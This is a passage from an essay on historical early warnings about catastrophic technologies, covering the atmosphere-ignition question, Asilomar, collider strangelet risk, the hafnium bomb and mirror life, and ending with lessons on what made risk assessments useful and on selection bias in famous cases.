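In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. His colleagues could check this by comparing how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The physicist Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction would die out.

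Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that energy losses would exceed energy gains however hot the air became. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers this a fairly definitive refutation. The three physicists still acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they thought further work highly desirable. They gave no numerical probability of disaster.

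In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been ready to cancel the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

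The physicists' calculation was therefore more useful than the probability, because other specialists could check each step. The procedure was weaker than the physics, since everyone who checked the danger worked for the project planning the test, and the people who would have died knew nothing about it.

### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, which began the pause that Hansson describes.

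About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They had very little evidence about how dangerous the experiments were, so they sorted them by how serious an accident might plausibly be, rather than trying to calculate the risk, and matched each class to a level of containment. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and advised against doing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence of safety accumulated.

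Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. The precautions may have prevented one, but later evidence suggests that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The conference was still a reasonable response of the kind Collingridge recommended, because the pause lasted only about seven months and officials could easily loosen the rules.

The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference around the time their government was secretly setting up Biopreparat, a large weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering. A voluntary pause could work among scientists who relied on the same journals and a few public funders, but it could not restrain a secret state programme.

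### Two colliders and a disputed margin of safety

In 1999 press reports suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. The most detailed scenario involved strangelets, and five things had to be true for it to happen:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some strangelets have a negative charge, so they attract ordinary nuclei.
3. The collider can produce them.
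4. They survive long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
5. They then absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three convincing. Brookhaven still commissioned a review from a group led by Wit Busza, and a second group, which included Alvaro De Rújula of CERN, published its own. Both also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. De Rújula's group used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. Such observations let the groups calculate upper limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten years of operation. The last column multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive.

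| Review | Basis | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Busza's group | Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza's group | Moon, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza's group | Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| De Rújula's group | Exploding stars, rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

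These are the revised figures. In their first version, Busza's group had a most cautious limit of 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". De Rújula's group said its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. Kent objected that the limit allowed for a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. There are 50 million ten-year periods in 500 million years, so at a risk of 1 in 50 million per period the chance of disaster would be

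1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

He also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which called for reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a maximum risk of about

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

or one in a million billion.

Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what limit would be acceptable, maintaining that theory alone ruled out a catastrophe. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that people do not normally accept an avoidable danger just because they already face a larger natural one. He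 gave more credit to the objection that he had ignored the benefits of physics, but pointed out that those benefits would make the risk worth taking without making it negligible.

De Rújula's reply has some merit, because an upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it. Kent himself says that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But the physicists had presented the limits as sufficient reassurance even without the theory, and they were much too high for that. Kent's complaint about procedure is also convincing. He understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. He wanted officials to agree on an acceptable risk before any particular experiment was proposed, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

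Brookhaven started the collider in 2000 and ran it for about 25 years. Before CERN started its larger machine, physicists there addressed a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. A dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast particles and have survived for billions of years. That argument is better evidence than the colliders' safe operation, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

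### The hafnium bomb

Some early warnings, such as those about the hafnium bomb, concern things that don't work. A rare form of hafnium stores about 1.3 billion joules per gram, as much as 300 kilograms of TNT. Carl Collins reported that X-rays could trigger the release of this energy, but physicists who failed to reproduce his result published their findings in 2001, so the question of whether the trigger worked had a good answer within about two years.

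Nobody built a weapon. The scientific assessment had worked, but no rule obliged the Defense Department to act on it, and the funding continued. Continuing the programme would have been harder if officials had agreed in 1999 to end it after a failed replication.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every such molecule at once. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. These are not the main concern, and they may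 be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The danger would come from mirror bacteria that could reproduce. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that attack bacteria, have evolved to recognise natural molecules. If they failed to recognise mirror bacteria, the bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread in the wild. Most existing antibiotics would not work on them. WHO thinks scientists could probably develop some new treatments for people, with great difficulty, but could not protect every other species at risk.

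Making mirror cells was recently a legitimate research goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for it, worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, with a long technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

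Scientists had discussed the risk of mirror life informally for decades before Adamala and her colleagues made the first thorough assessment. They thought the ability to create it was at least ten years away. Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, give a range of 10 to 30 years. Institutions responded quickly to the assessment. WHO published its account in February 2026. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for governments to agree on "red lines", meaning research steps that nobody should take, well before mirror life becomes feasible.

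The US government went further on 20 July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban. The policy does not define a mirror organism or specify how early in the research the prohibition begins. It also acknowledges that stopping such work at every American organisation would require legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that microbiologists objected that the policy could hinder research on infectious diseases, though their objection did not concern mirror life.

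Specialists still disagree about the danger. At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, participants questioned whether mirror bacteria could survive in nature, how well they would compete for food and how quickly an immune system would respond. One thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Another suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records these as individual views, not a consensus. At a later meeting in Geneva, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science-policy adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of a framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

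The number of organisations repeating the warning is also a poor measure of how well the science supports it. Eleven of the scientists who wrote the *Science* article advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. The fund also provides the secretariat for an international group that is drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. WHO relied on the same technical report. The warning may still be right, but independent tests of the immune response to individual mirror molecules would be more informative than another statement.

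Governments have less reason to race for mirror life than they had for the atomic bomb, since mirror bacteria could harm the country that made them as easily as its enemies. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy is not feasible and an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Think Global Health adds that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, since it would be hard to stop a determined attacker once the technology was available. It is too early to know whether the warning about mirror life was correct, but it has already changed research plans. Little has been lost as a result, because chemists could provide most of the benefits of mirror bacteria more safely.

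### What made an assessment useful

The most useful assessments examined a specific mechanism, asked a question that someone could answer, and came when somebody had a decision to make.

| Case | Mechanism | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Chain reaction in uranium-235 | How much would a bomb need? | Whether to start a programme |
| Burning atmosphere | Fusion of nitrogen nuclei | Would the air lose heat faster than it gained it? | Whether to test the bomb |
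| Recombinant DNA | Escape of altered bacteria | Could laboratory strains survive outside? | Whether to resume experiments, and how |
| Brookhaven collider | Runaway strangelets | What have natural collisions done? | Whether to start the machine |
| Hafnium bomb | Release of energy by X-rays | Do stronger X-rays have any effect? | Whether to keep funding it |
| Mirror life | Bacteria that escape immune defences | How do immune systems respond to mirror molecules? | Which research to fund or prohibit |

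Rutherford answered a very broad question about atomic power, using only the methods he knew. Frisch's question was only about uranium-235, so it was much easier to answer correctly.

A good assessment does not by itself make people safer. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum had all three features of a good assessment, and governments used it to build the atomic bomb. The biologists at Asilomar had good reason to act on a warning, because they wanted to avoid an accident and could give up a few experiments without losing their careers. Assessors should therefore ask who will receive their findings and what those people would gain by ignoring or exploiting the findings.

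### Why famous cases mislead

People remember warnings that came true and a few spectacular mistakes. Suppose scientists issue 100 early warnings and five prove correct. If historians write about all five but only five of the 95 false alarms, half of the warnings they describe will be correct, although only one in 20 of all the warnings was.

The bias can also work the other way. A warning that prevents a disaster may leave nothing dramatic to record, and later writers may call it a false alarm. No history can include a warning that people ignored before going extinct. Six well-known cases therefore cannot show how often early assessment succeeds. To find out, institutions would have to record every assessment when they made it, including what result would prove it wrong, and check all of them years later.
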